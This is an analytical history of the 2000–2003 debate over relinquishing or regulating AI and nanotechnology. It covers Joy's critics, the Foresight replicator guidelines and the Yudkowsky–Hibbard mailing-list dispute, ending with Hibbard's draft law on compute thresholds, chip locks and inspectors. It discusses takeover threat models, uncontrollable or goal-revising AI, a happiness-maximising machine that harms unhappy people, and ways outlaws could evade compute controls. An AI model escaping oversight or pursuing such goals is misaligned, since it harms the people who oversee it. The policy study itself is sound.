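More's argument about disarmament is weakest when applied to AI. It assumes a weapon that its owner can control, so that the good side is safer for having it first. The fear about superintelligence is that its owner could not control it, in which case a responsible laboratory that won the race might cause the accident itself. He did take "runaway" AI seriously, and called the danger from genetic engineering insignificant by comparison. He suggested that AI received less attention than nanotechnology because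 it seemed to move further away with every step towards it. But the only protections he offered were unspecified "preventative measures against rogue AIs" and the hope that people would absorb the new technology into their bodies and organisations fast enough to avoid a contest. Warwick had relied on the same idea. For it to work, implants would have to improve at least as fast as machines that don't have to be compatible with a body, and More gave no reason to expect that.

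More objected on ethical grounds that giving up the new technologies might prolong the suffering of billions of people from disease and hunger. He also described ageing as a "serial extinction" that happens one person at a time. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite and believing requires little. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the wager is notorious for working even when the probability is tiny, and More himself wrote that Joy assigned a high probability to extinction. His objection about suffering is fair against a ban on genetics, but his example for AI was implants that restore hearing and sight, which do not require a superintelligence. More also valued progress above mere survival, as few legislators would, and so wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if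 it improved the odds of survival.

Kurzweil's disagreement was much narrower. He accepted that the dangers were real, said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. In October 2000, Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a field to give up. He considered nanotechnology too broad because it was the outcome of a trend towards smaller components across all of technology, not a single project. He argued that a country that opted out would be committing "economic suicide", and that a ban would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise.

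Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, under which nanotechnologists would give up building anything able to replicate in a natural environment. They might also adopt Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a device has to fetch the instructions for building copies of itself from a secure central server. If the server stops sending them, the device stops multiplying. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulatory bodies, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He is usually remembered as Joy's opponent, but he asked for government oversight more plainly than Sawyer did. He testified to Congress in 2003.

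The argument that a ban would drive research underground is strongest for research that is easy to do in secret. One competent laboratory can make a pathogen, so prohibition may well leave that work to the worst people. A project that needs hundreds of specialists and one of the world's largest computers is harder to hide, and going into hiding would at least slow it down. On the trends that Kurzweil himself relied on, computing would get cheaper and this obstacle would shrink every year. This suggests that limits on AI would be easiest to enforce early, when hardly anyone saw a need for them.

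Kurzweil's proposal also has a gap, because he never named the line of AI research that a responsible engineer should give up. He listed robots that outthink people among Joy's three dangers and asked who could say that they would stay friendly, but every example of fine-grained relinquishment in the article concerns physical machines that copy themselves. He took reassurance from computer viruses, which by his estimate did damage equal to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of the computers and networks they infect. He thought people would respond far more vigorously to something lethal. Perhaps they would, but programmers learned to fight viruses by dealing with thousands of harmless ones, and the people writing viruses were no cleverer than the people writing the defences.

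### Whether society would brake anyway

Brown and Duguid doubted that technological development was as unstoppable as Joy thought. They first replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), which they expanded the following year. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he extrapolated a technology as though nothing else in the world would react to it. Their favourite example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted cars running on reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Protest, regulation, treaties, accidents and engineering problems had got in the way.

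Within a few years, genetically modified crops had gone from seeming unstoppable to facing opposition. Brown and Duguid cited StarLink, a modified maize that contaminated other grain. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from the licence, and the cleanup was costing hundreds of millions. A company that learns of such a case has a reason to be careful even without a law.

They listed regulation among the things that can slow a technology, so they were not really arguing against it. They called for "radically new institutions", comparable to those the United States created in the early twentieth century and again for atomic energy, and they praised delay and hesitation as useful when speed is part of the problem. They also admitted that a warning like Joy's can prove false because people heed it. On this account, people still have to act to slow the technology, and Joy was trying to persuade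 them to do so. Unlike Joy, they wanted to keep the response in proportion. They pointed to Thomas Malthus, whose exaggerated forecast of overpopulation had provided a rationale for the harsh English Poor Laws, and warned that fear of technology might make civil liberties look expendable, a risk that Joy's proposed inspections of private research do carry.

Their examples are weak because they involve society reacting to dangers it could see. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened people, and society survived to respond. That kind of correction works well for a technology that fails locally and repeatedly, but it would suit AI only if the takeoff were soft, meaning gradual.

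Their argument about AI itself was mostly that it was far away. They called worries about robots "premature" and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at an MIT conference on humanoid robots in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, had collectively answered zero. They described the machines of 2000 accurately, but their account was a poor guide to the progress machines would make with language, and nobody could have been certain enough to give a zero to something that might "eventually" happen. Their better argument was that any replicating machine depends on its surroundings, so people can control it by controlling those. Computer users, for instance, can disconnect from a network or shut down. Warwick's objection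 about switching off the internet applies to this argument.

In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued against stopping computer science and AI research for fear that machines would surpass people. He wrote that faster chips do not make a machine smarter, any more than moving your arms faster makes you smarter, and that nothing on the research horizon would lead to real intelligence. He also thought inventors were hopeless at foreseeing consequences. The engineers who built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for example, wanted to avoid buying expensive computers for contractors.

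It is hard to hold both views with much confidence, because if nobody can foresee where research leads, Dertouzos could not know that it was not leading to intelligent machines. He advised waiting for evidence that went beyond imagination and staying "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". This puts him with the people who would accept limits later, although he did not say how anyone would know that danger was imminent.

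Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership of American supercomputing centres, wrote in July 2000 that he disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but thought Joy had begun "an invaluable discussion". He did not explain where the analysis failed. He objected that Joy had picked only three technologies when ordinary computing already raised hard questions. For example, vets were implanting identity chips in pets, and Karin asked whether anyone should do the same to small children. He wanted the developers of a technology to discuss its social benefits and dangers themselves, and wrote that if they left this to politicians, pundits and professional ethicists, "we will deserve what we get". He did not ask for any rules, but his attitude was much more useful than the British AI society's refusal to make long-term predictions.

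### The nanotechnology guidelines

Nanotechnologists already had an alternative in the guidelines that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000, the most detailed safety rules to come out of this debate. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, designers could make a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, have it wait for broadcast instructions as in Merkle's design, or set a date on which it stops working. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it, which would prevent mutation and therefore evolution. The guidelines also called for replicating systems to leave audit trails and for developers to share the means of production only with people who had agreed to the guidelines.

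The guidelines were voluntary. The Foresight Institute's working group did not endorse a treaty, reasoning that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. But it wrote that the guidelines should eventually become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, possibly with laboratory certification, unannounced inspections and stiff penalties. The head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before awarding grants, which would have provided some of the leverage that the NIH had over gene splicing. The institute thought full nanotechnology was still decades off, which left time to start with voluntary rules and make them stricter later.

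No comparable design rules existed for AI, and copying the nanotechnologists' document would not have produced them. The nanotechnologists could write theirs because they had a fairly definite idea of the machine they feared and how it would go wrong. Some of their measures, such as audit trails and expiry dates, could also work for software. The main safeguard could not, because it works by depriving a mindless device of something it needs, and Vinge's objection to confinement applies to any device with a mind.

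Joy took part in this more modest effort. In May 2000, two months after his essay appeared, the institute invited him to a workshop discussion of version 3.6 of the guidelines, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless laboratories more, so the requirement would reward caution without banning any experiments. Version 3.7 mentions a possible insurance discount for developers who certify that they comply, but it lists required insurance only among ways to enforce later versions. In April 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) still described the text as a draft, by then the sixth.

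## Whether to regulate: the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard, 2001 to 2003

By June 2001, a year after the Foresight Institute published its nanotechnology guidelines, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) had recommended a set of design features for AI. SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a non-profit started in 2000 to build safe superintelligence. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind the features at book length. He wanted what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are, and stay, good for people.

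Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, took the danger at least as seriously as Joy had. He thought that most kinds of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction. Yet he opposed regulation, and in the headings of his policy chapter he put a minus sign after both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment". Many people who shared his fears also opposed regulation. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued for it in 2003 on SL4, a mailing list for people who expected a singularity, he found that most members disagreed with him.

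### Computing power and the cost of delay

Yudkowsky began with the same hardware trend as Moravec and Kurzweil, but he thought the computing power needed for AI depended on how clever the researchers were rather than on matching the brain. The cleverer they were, the less they would need. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that starts far above the human level and sinks slowly as computers improve. Peaks below the line represent the best current projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak.

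Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but not to make it friendly, which is a problem of design and understanding. While computing is scarce, only somebody brilliant can build an AI, and that person can probably handle safety too. Once computing is plentiful, "any good hacker" may be able to build one, and with enough computing an AI might emerge by accident. Plentiful computing would also favour directed evolution, de Garis's method of breeding programs, which Yudkowsky thought made friendliness harder to achieve. A project that skipped safety would then have a real lead. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, but not a hundred.

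Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should come as soon as possible after computers became fast enough for AI at all, and that a law slowing AI researchers but not chipmakers would make things worse.

That conclusion is right about such a law, but the argument leaves out what people can learn in the meantime. Yudkowsky admitted in 2003 that his theory of friendliness was incomplete. If a delay stopped people from building AI but let them keep studying how to make it safe, it would help by his own account. He answered that a real ban would not be so selective, and that it would cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI and drive the projects out of public view. That may be true, but it is a prediction about politics and does not follow from facts about computing power.

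Yudkowsky was scathing about Joy's plan. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that there is no such "we". The United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI, but computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of a country that refused to comply, then of a faction, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He would believe that the world could halt progress in computing only after it gave up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought that if governments outlawed AI research, the leading project would probably belong to a rogue state or fringe group that cared less about safety.

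Max More's argument that a ban would disarm the responsible assumes that whoever builds the machine can control it. Yudkowsky did not assume this, and favoured responsible builders because they were more likely to make an AI that nobody had to control. He still needed a reason to think legal projects would care about safety, and in 2001 hardly any did.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who hear about a risk of extinction tend to avoid it without checking whether the alternative is more dangerous. They may reject a plan that carries a 20 per cent risk in favour of one that has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of ending in a 90 per cent risk. The second plan's overall risk is about 86 per cent. The larger risk he had in mind was partly nanotechnology. He argued that a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help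 them handle AI. The percentages are only an illustration, and he gave no reason to think that building AI promptly was the 20 per cent option.

### Yudkowsky's objections to regulation

Yudkowsky argued against regulation because he expected lawmakers to choose whatever safety rule sounded most plausible. He thought that rule would require some "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, as every proposal he had heard did, in the manner of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Such rules treat the AI as a captive that would rebel if it could. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was friendly by preference and could notice and correct mistakes in its own goals. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote. He thought a legislator would probably see the ability to revise goals as a loophole and forbid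 it, which would outlaw the feature he was relying on for safety.

Hibbard wanted regulation, but not Asimov's laws. He thought such laws were hopelessly ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

Yudkowsky's next objection was that nobody could check compliance. He compared his own recommendations with the Foresight guidelines. An inspector can fairly easily find out whether a replicating device encrypts its blueprint. It would be harder, but possible, to find out whether an AI project had used the main parts of his design. But no inspector could tell whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their moral reasoning to the AI. He likened a friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only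 looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could apply objectively and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI.

This is a good objection to relying on a checklist, but rejecting all regulation on these grounds would be too strict, since few safety laws guarantee anything. Brake inspections do not prevent every crash, and a rule that raised the chance of survival from poor to fair would be well worth having.

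Yudkowsky was fairer about review boards. He granted that a board of scientists could do some good even if it understood the subject less well than the average researcher, as long as at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But he thought the board would also do damage by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. If one careless project can kill everyone, however, stopping it is worth a good deal of damage elsewhere, and Yudkowsky himself thought that the number of capable projects might grow.

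Yudkowsky preferred to trust what he called the existing force for safety. The most advanced projects, he argued, would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem. He also predicted that friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one.

Yudkowsky's own argument about computing power undermines this safeguard, because the faster computers become, the less brilliant the winning team has to be. He saw this, and wrote that if money came to matter more than researchers' intelligence, safety would depend on how widely a workable theory had spread. If safety added so little to the work, and if someone could write a law requiring it, that law would not have been much of a burden.

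### Selective support

The policy that got a plus sign was "selective support", or choosing the technology one would like to see first and supporting it. The Singularity Institute was doing this with its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt its theory. Yudkowsky also thought informal outside pressure could help if it came from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

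Selective support has a practical advantage over a law because every researcher who takes up safety work does some good, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes. But its only way of dealing with a project whose researchers won't be persuaded is to finish first. Selective support was also a reason to give money to the Singularity Institute, as stated in the chapter's recommendations, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

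### Hibbard's case for democratic control

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where he wrote software that displayed weather data in three dimensions. He had reached his view before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The contents page of his book draft *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard, 2001), dated 7 April, already lists sections on public control and on outlaws.

Hibbard summarised the draft in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He thought Kurzweil's estimate of thirty years to intelligent machines was too optimistic, and expected them within about a hundred years. He thought they would develop in the servers that connect people's computers and appliances. The value of a network grows roughly with the square of the number of people on it, so these servers would tend towards a monopoly, with one or a few minds in constant, intimate contact with everybody.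 Hibbard agreed with Joy that a ban was unlikely, because voters would not turn down wealth without work. But he expected them to approve a rule that intelligent machines must love all humans, much as they approve of safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard's finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, came out in 2002. In it he predicted machines as intelligent as humans "within the next century or so" (quoted in MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). In the chapter *Public Education and Control* (Hibbard, 2002), he argued that machines might serve their own interests or those of a small group, and that they would serve everyone only if the public understood the issues and took control of their design. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's online description of the book, Hibbard feared that the new technologies would bring radical inequality and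 wanted a widespread political movement to resist it.

Hibbard took this argument to the Singularity Institute on 9 May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which called the Institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error". He granted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many would want to benefit everyone. But he argued that wealthy organisations would get the ideas by reading them, buying them or employing the people who had them, and that a government might seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. The owners would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profit for a company and political or military power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement, pressing for regulation and an agency to monitor AI development,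 could force the owners to protect everybody's interests.

This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers, since they usually work for someone else. Hibbard was also right that the largest AI systems would belong to very rich organisations. His argument is weaker on governments, because he counted them among the institutions that would misuse AI, and his agency would be part of one. He relied on the public movement to keep the government honest. Public pressure might work for regulating household chemicals, but voters would find it much harder to supervise a secret military project.

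### Selfish owners or accidents

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day of the critique, under the subject line "Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", that Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and the danger is that somebody will do it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build an AI to maximise its profits would not end up ruling anyone, because it would not know how to make the AI do what it wanted and would get an AI that did something else. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give an AI a chosen set of values could easily find a fair set, he thought, and would not want to do anything so "small and mean" as to keep the benefits for themselves.

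Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected, including that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that there will be no hard takeoff, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. In *Re*, of 11 May, Hibbard (2003) denied holding several of these, saying, for example, that he had never claimed safe AI would be easy to build. But he defended relying on government workers, pointing out that Americans already expect them to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. He conceded that regulation might fail, but argued that without a political movement "unsafe AI is a sure thing".

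Hibbard feared an AI that does what a selfish owner wants, while Yudkowsky feared one that does what nobody wants. Both could happen, and fearing one is no reason to dismiss the other. The least convincing part of Yudkowsky's message is his confidence that anyone able to build a controllable AI would be too wise to abuse it, since many brilliant people have worked for bad governments.

Even if the danger is an accident, regulation could still be useful, since much safety law deals with accidents. The objection to regulation is that nobody knew what to require. Yudkowsky said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. The comparison with nuclear power fails here, because engineers know how reactors go wrong and inspectors know what to measure. But Yudkowsky's admission is also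 a problem for selective support, because the institute was trying to spread a theory that, by his own account, would not protect people who merely followed it.

### Prohibit, leave alone or regulate

On 26 May Hibbard gathered his answers into one long message, *RE* (Hibbard, 2003), which set out three choices: society could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, the policy Hibbard attributed to the Singularity Institute and most of the mailing list; or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible because it would mean stopping technological progress worldwide. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible. He expected people who had grown up on science fiction to be frightened once machines surprised them with their intelligence, and to no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also put the probability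 of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, though he gave no calculation. He called regulation "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

Hibbard then answered the objections one by one. He replied to the complaint that officials are too stupid to understand an AI design by pointing out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. More importantly, he would require designers to prove to regulators that a design was safe. This deals with part of Yudkowsky's worry about verification, because the government would not have to show that a design was dangerous. But if nobody can show that any design is safe, an honest regulator would approve none, which would amount to the prohibition that Hibbard thought impossible.

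Some list members feared that regulation would slow down law-abiding projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard thought the outlaws would be slower, because they would have to hide their computers, their staff and their use of networks. He added that the government might run its own safe AI project. He noted that the federal budget was about $2.3 trillion and the defence budget $0.4 trillion, and found it easy to imagine a project on that scale once voters were alarmed. This answer is reasonable as long as AI needs enormous resources, but if the requirement keeps falling, as Yudkowsky described, outlaws will eventually need very little.

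Hibbard said least about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the remaining dictatorships would gradually disappear and that democracies would learn to work together. He also thought that democracies, being richer, might build a safe superintelligence first. His plan, too, therefore depended partly on the right side building superintelligence first.

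Even so, Hibbard thought in 2003 that it was too early for a law. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" while there were many experiments but "nothing approaching real intelligence". He wanted it once some project achieved a breakthrough, which he expected to take decades because no current research was making progress on what he called the grounding problem. He explained that a program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He wanted public education and a political movement to start immediately, so that voters would be ready to insist on strict rules once a breakthrough came.

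### How much depended on the takeoff

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, said the key division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. He made the point in a comment of 23 May, which Hibbard quoted at the head of his long message. Goertzel said that government regulation and careful peer review, the possibilities Hibbard was exploring, were potentially relevant to a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute was saying applied better to a hard one. He expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

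Hibbard largely accepted this. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because hard technical problems would remain after the first success and a machine would need a great deal of experience to acquire good judgement, just as people take decades to mature. He thought the public would probably hear about the machines too, because somebody on the project would talk. If the takeoff was too fast for governments to react, he wrote, there was no point in worrying about regulation. Yudkowsky conceded, for his part, that he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics" if an AI could not improve itself rapidly and there were variables that officials could understand and voters could argue about.

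Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard had much evidence about how fast a machine's intelligence would rise. The comparison with human maturity is doubtful because each child has to learn from scratch, whereas one machine can copy what another has learned, as Bostrom had pointed out in 1998. Yudkowsky expected a fast rise partly because transistors are faster than neurons and an AI could improve its own design. His reasons were plausible, but nobody could test them in 2003.

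Takeoff speed explains only part of the disagreement. Even in a soft takeoff, which would give inspectors years to learn, somebody would have to work out what a safe design looks like. If a hard takeoff is possible, one could conclude that the rules must be in place beforehand. Neither man drew that conclusion, because Hibbard did not expect a hard takeoff and Yudkowsky could not think of a rule that would help. A plan like Hibbard's, which waits for a breakthrough, works only if the breakthrough leaves enough time to pass a law.

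### Whether to trust voters

The argument became more heated when it turned to democracy. Samantha Atkins wrote in *Re* (21 May 2003) that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map, barely understand simple algebra and do not deserve Hibbard's faith in them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re* (29 May 2003) that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard put both extracts on his website as examples of contempt for the public, so they probably show his opponents at their harshest. The extracts reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, whose movements also claimed to act for humanity. In *Re* (30 May 2003), Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

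Hibbard's better argument was about consent. On 29 May, Hibbard (2003) wrote in *Re* that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want it to survive should respect it enough to ask. Yudkowsky's doubts about Congress don't refute this, since the public can have the right to make a decision even if it decides ignorantly. But consent doesn't make a bad safety rule work, and if an AI safety rule fails, there might be no voters left to correct it.

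Neither man changed his position in the next few years. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) again called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. That December, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, he complained that the institute's newer theory still discounted politics before the singularity (Hibbard, 2005).

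Yudkowsky restated his side in a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that "majoritarian strategies", which need most people to go along with them, take "substantial time and enormous effort", and that it is "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change. James Hughes, a transhumanist who wanted the movement to work through liberal democracy, quoted this in *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010) as a sign of anti-democratic thinking. He accused Yudkowsky of wanting humanity to hand over its self-government to machines.

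The passage that Hughes quoted is only about feasibility, and its comparison on that point is hard to dispute. It leaves out whether spending a hundred million dollars would produce a safe superintelligence. If it would not, global political change might be the better choice, even though it is harder to achieve.

By 2010 the institute's position had softened slightly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still argued against Joy that the benefits of AI and the advantage it gave over competitors would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They also warned that an AI might reach superintelligence before policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. But they listed methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an AI arms race as useful research. Yudkowsky eventually adopted a majoritarian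 strategy himself, calling for a worldwide halt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023).

### The challenge to name one rule

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The rule did not have to guarantee anything, as in 2001. Hibbard only had to believe that it would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it.

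This was a fair thing to ask, because neither Warwick nor Joy had spelled out a rule that a government could enforce. Hibbard had said he wanted the law to achieve machines that love all humans, but he had not yet drafted the rule. The request was also a little one-sided, because nobody knew yet what a dangerous AI would look like, and a legislature can set up an agency first and let it write the rules as it learns. Yudkowsky came close to naming a rule a few days later. He wrote that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he considered "invariably fatal". The design relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

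Hibbard said his case rested on how dangerous AI would be without regulation, and acknowledged that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement. He still sent the list a draft rule three days after the challenge.

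## A draft AI law from May 2003 and how it would have worked

Hibbard's draft was one sentence long, with two definitions and some notes on enforcement. He called it his "initial crack" at a regulation and expected a real one, written with many experts, to be much longer (Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, mailing-list message of 29 May).

### What the rule required

The rule covered any artifact that could learn and carry out at least N mathematical operations per second. Hibbard guessed from the opinions of various experts that N should be about 10¹⁵, or a million billion. Any such machine had to have "human happiness" as its "only initial reinforcement value".

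A reinforcement value is whatever a learning machine counts as reward. The machine tries actions, learns which ones lead to reward, and does those more often. Animals learn this way too, as Hibbard had explained in 2001, and their basic values include eating, reproducing and avoiding pain. The reward often comes long after the action that earned it, so a chess player who wins on the fortieth move has to work out that the twelfth move was the good one. Hibbard thought an intelligent learner would do this by using a model of the world to trace causes and predict results. The word "initial" allowed the machine to acquire other aims later, as people who begin by wanting food learn to want money.

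Whenever a separate program detected happy people, it would reward the large machine. Experts in human behaviour would train this program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language by supervised learning, using examples that people had labelled. An inspector could check this arrangement fairly easily by looking at which program supplied the reward, and to that extent the draft met Yudkowsky's challenge.

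The definition of "learning" was less successful. Hibbard defined it as a system's responses to inputs changing over time, which includes spam filters and search engines. The definition may also be too narrow, because if a company trains a program and then freezes it, the finished product no longer learns, and the rule would apply only to the machine that did the training. Most weather models did not learn, so the rule did not cover them. A "mundane" learning program that needed more than N operations per second could get an exemption if inspectors verified how its owner used it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

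The word "only" would have caused trouble too. Hibbard wrote in his 2005 paper that intelligent machines need a reward for accurate prediction to learn their model of the world, and the 2003 draft, taken literally, would have prohibited that design. The draft also did not specify whose happiness counted or how to add up different people's happiness, although Hibbard had warned in 2001 that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. A committee could have repaired these faults without changing the basic idea.

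### Two schemes for enforcement

Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem" but thought it would be temporary, because enforcement had to work only until the singularity, when safe machines would take over the job. He argued in 2005 that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting outlaw technology. The plan therefore depends heavily on the happiness rule, because if the required goal is wrong, the inspectors will eventually hand enforcement over to a dangerous machine.

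Under Hibbard's stricter scheme, only the government could develop learning machines at or above N, much as only the government had built atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. Private companies could contribute staff, and rival designs could compete within the project, as the "Fat Man" and "Little Boy" bombs had. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. Hibbard hoped that the project's huge resources would draw talented designers away from illegal work. But the scheme would give a government a monopoly, and he distrusted governments too. Hibbard (2014) acknowledged in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a single system with absolute power over humanity would be a great temptation to abuse it.

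The milder scheme kept the government project but also licensed outside projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their design complied. Embedding inspectors is a good idea for a learning machine, because its behaviour depends on choices that may be hard to reconstruct afterwards. But it also exposes the inspectors to the team's hopes and temptations. Hibbard later had this worry about the people who test advanced AI, because they would know that the machine could serve their private purposes if they let it act in the real world. He recommended publishing the test results as a defence.

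To find illegal projects, the authorities would watch chips and people. Anyone could buy chips, but few companies owned the factories that made them. The computer industry was already discussing a scheme called TCPA, which could put copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed it but proposed something very similar for AI. Every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, would contain a lock. If the chip detected that it was part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, in which processors constantly need each other's results, it would stop until it had an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of these chips and reserve them for inspected computing centres.

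With M at 1,000, the lock starts at 10¹² operations per second. Hibbard thought chips that fast would be plenty for pictures and sound at home, and that the chip technology of the time would stop improving at about that speed. With M at 10,000, the lock starts at 10¹¹, so the home chips he had in mind would have needed a lock. The lock would also have stopped some computers that the rule did not cover. For example, a weather forecasting centre would have needed a certificate because its models were tightly coupled, even though they did not learn.

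Slower chips would have no lock, and a buyer could connect any number of them. One of Hibbard's own "wild cards" involves this gap: he imagined Saddam Hussein spending truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and some brilliant designers, who would build an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan. A PlayStation 2 could carry out about 6 billion operations per second, far too few to need a lock, but a million of them add up to six times N. In practice, connecting them would waste much of that power.

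Hibbard relied on informers to expose projects like this. Many people would know something about an ambitious AI project, and he expected some of them to take bribes or to quarrel and turn each other in. The police would have to be neither corrupt nor lazy, which was another reason he wanted an aggressive public movement. Relying on informers is probably the soundest part of the enforcement plan as long as building AI takes a large staff. It would not help much against a foreign government that protected its own project, as Saddam's government would have.

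Hibbard proposed that treaties with other countries prohibit the military use of learning machines faster than N. New international bodies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would coordinate inspections. Nuclear inspections are easier, however, because enriching uranium takes special equipment, while a computer used for weather forecasting can also train an AI.

### What N meant in 2003 and what it means now

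In May 2003 no computer came near N. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like the one that housed the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer. He put its speed at 4 × 10¹³ (40 trillion) operations per second, one twenty-fifth of N. *The Current Status of the Earth Simulator* gives a similar peak speed, 40.96 trillion. The machine reached 35.86 trillion on the standard test, and TOP500 (2003), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, put it first that June. The law would therefore have applied to nothing when it passed, which suited Hibbard's view that regulation should wait for a breakthrough. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach N on the standard test.

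Hibbard wanted N low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than human. Whether 10¹⁵ was low enough depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. Moravec's estimate was 10¹⁴, a tenth of N, and if he was right, machines could match or somewhat exceed people without coming under the law. By Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, twenty times N, the law would apply long before a machine had the brain's computing power.

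Today a single chip comes close to N or exceeds it. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a chip designed for the arithmetic of machine learning) released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 99 per cent of N. The peak speed of its successor, the B200, is more than twice N. These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. In the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, the H100 reaches about 6.7 × 10¹³, which is a fifteenth of N but still faster than the entire Earth Simulator. Hibbard's draft did not specify which kind of operation counts, so the H100 could be almost at the limit or far below it.

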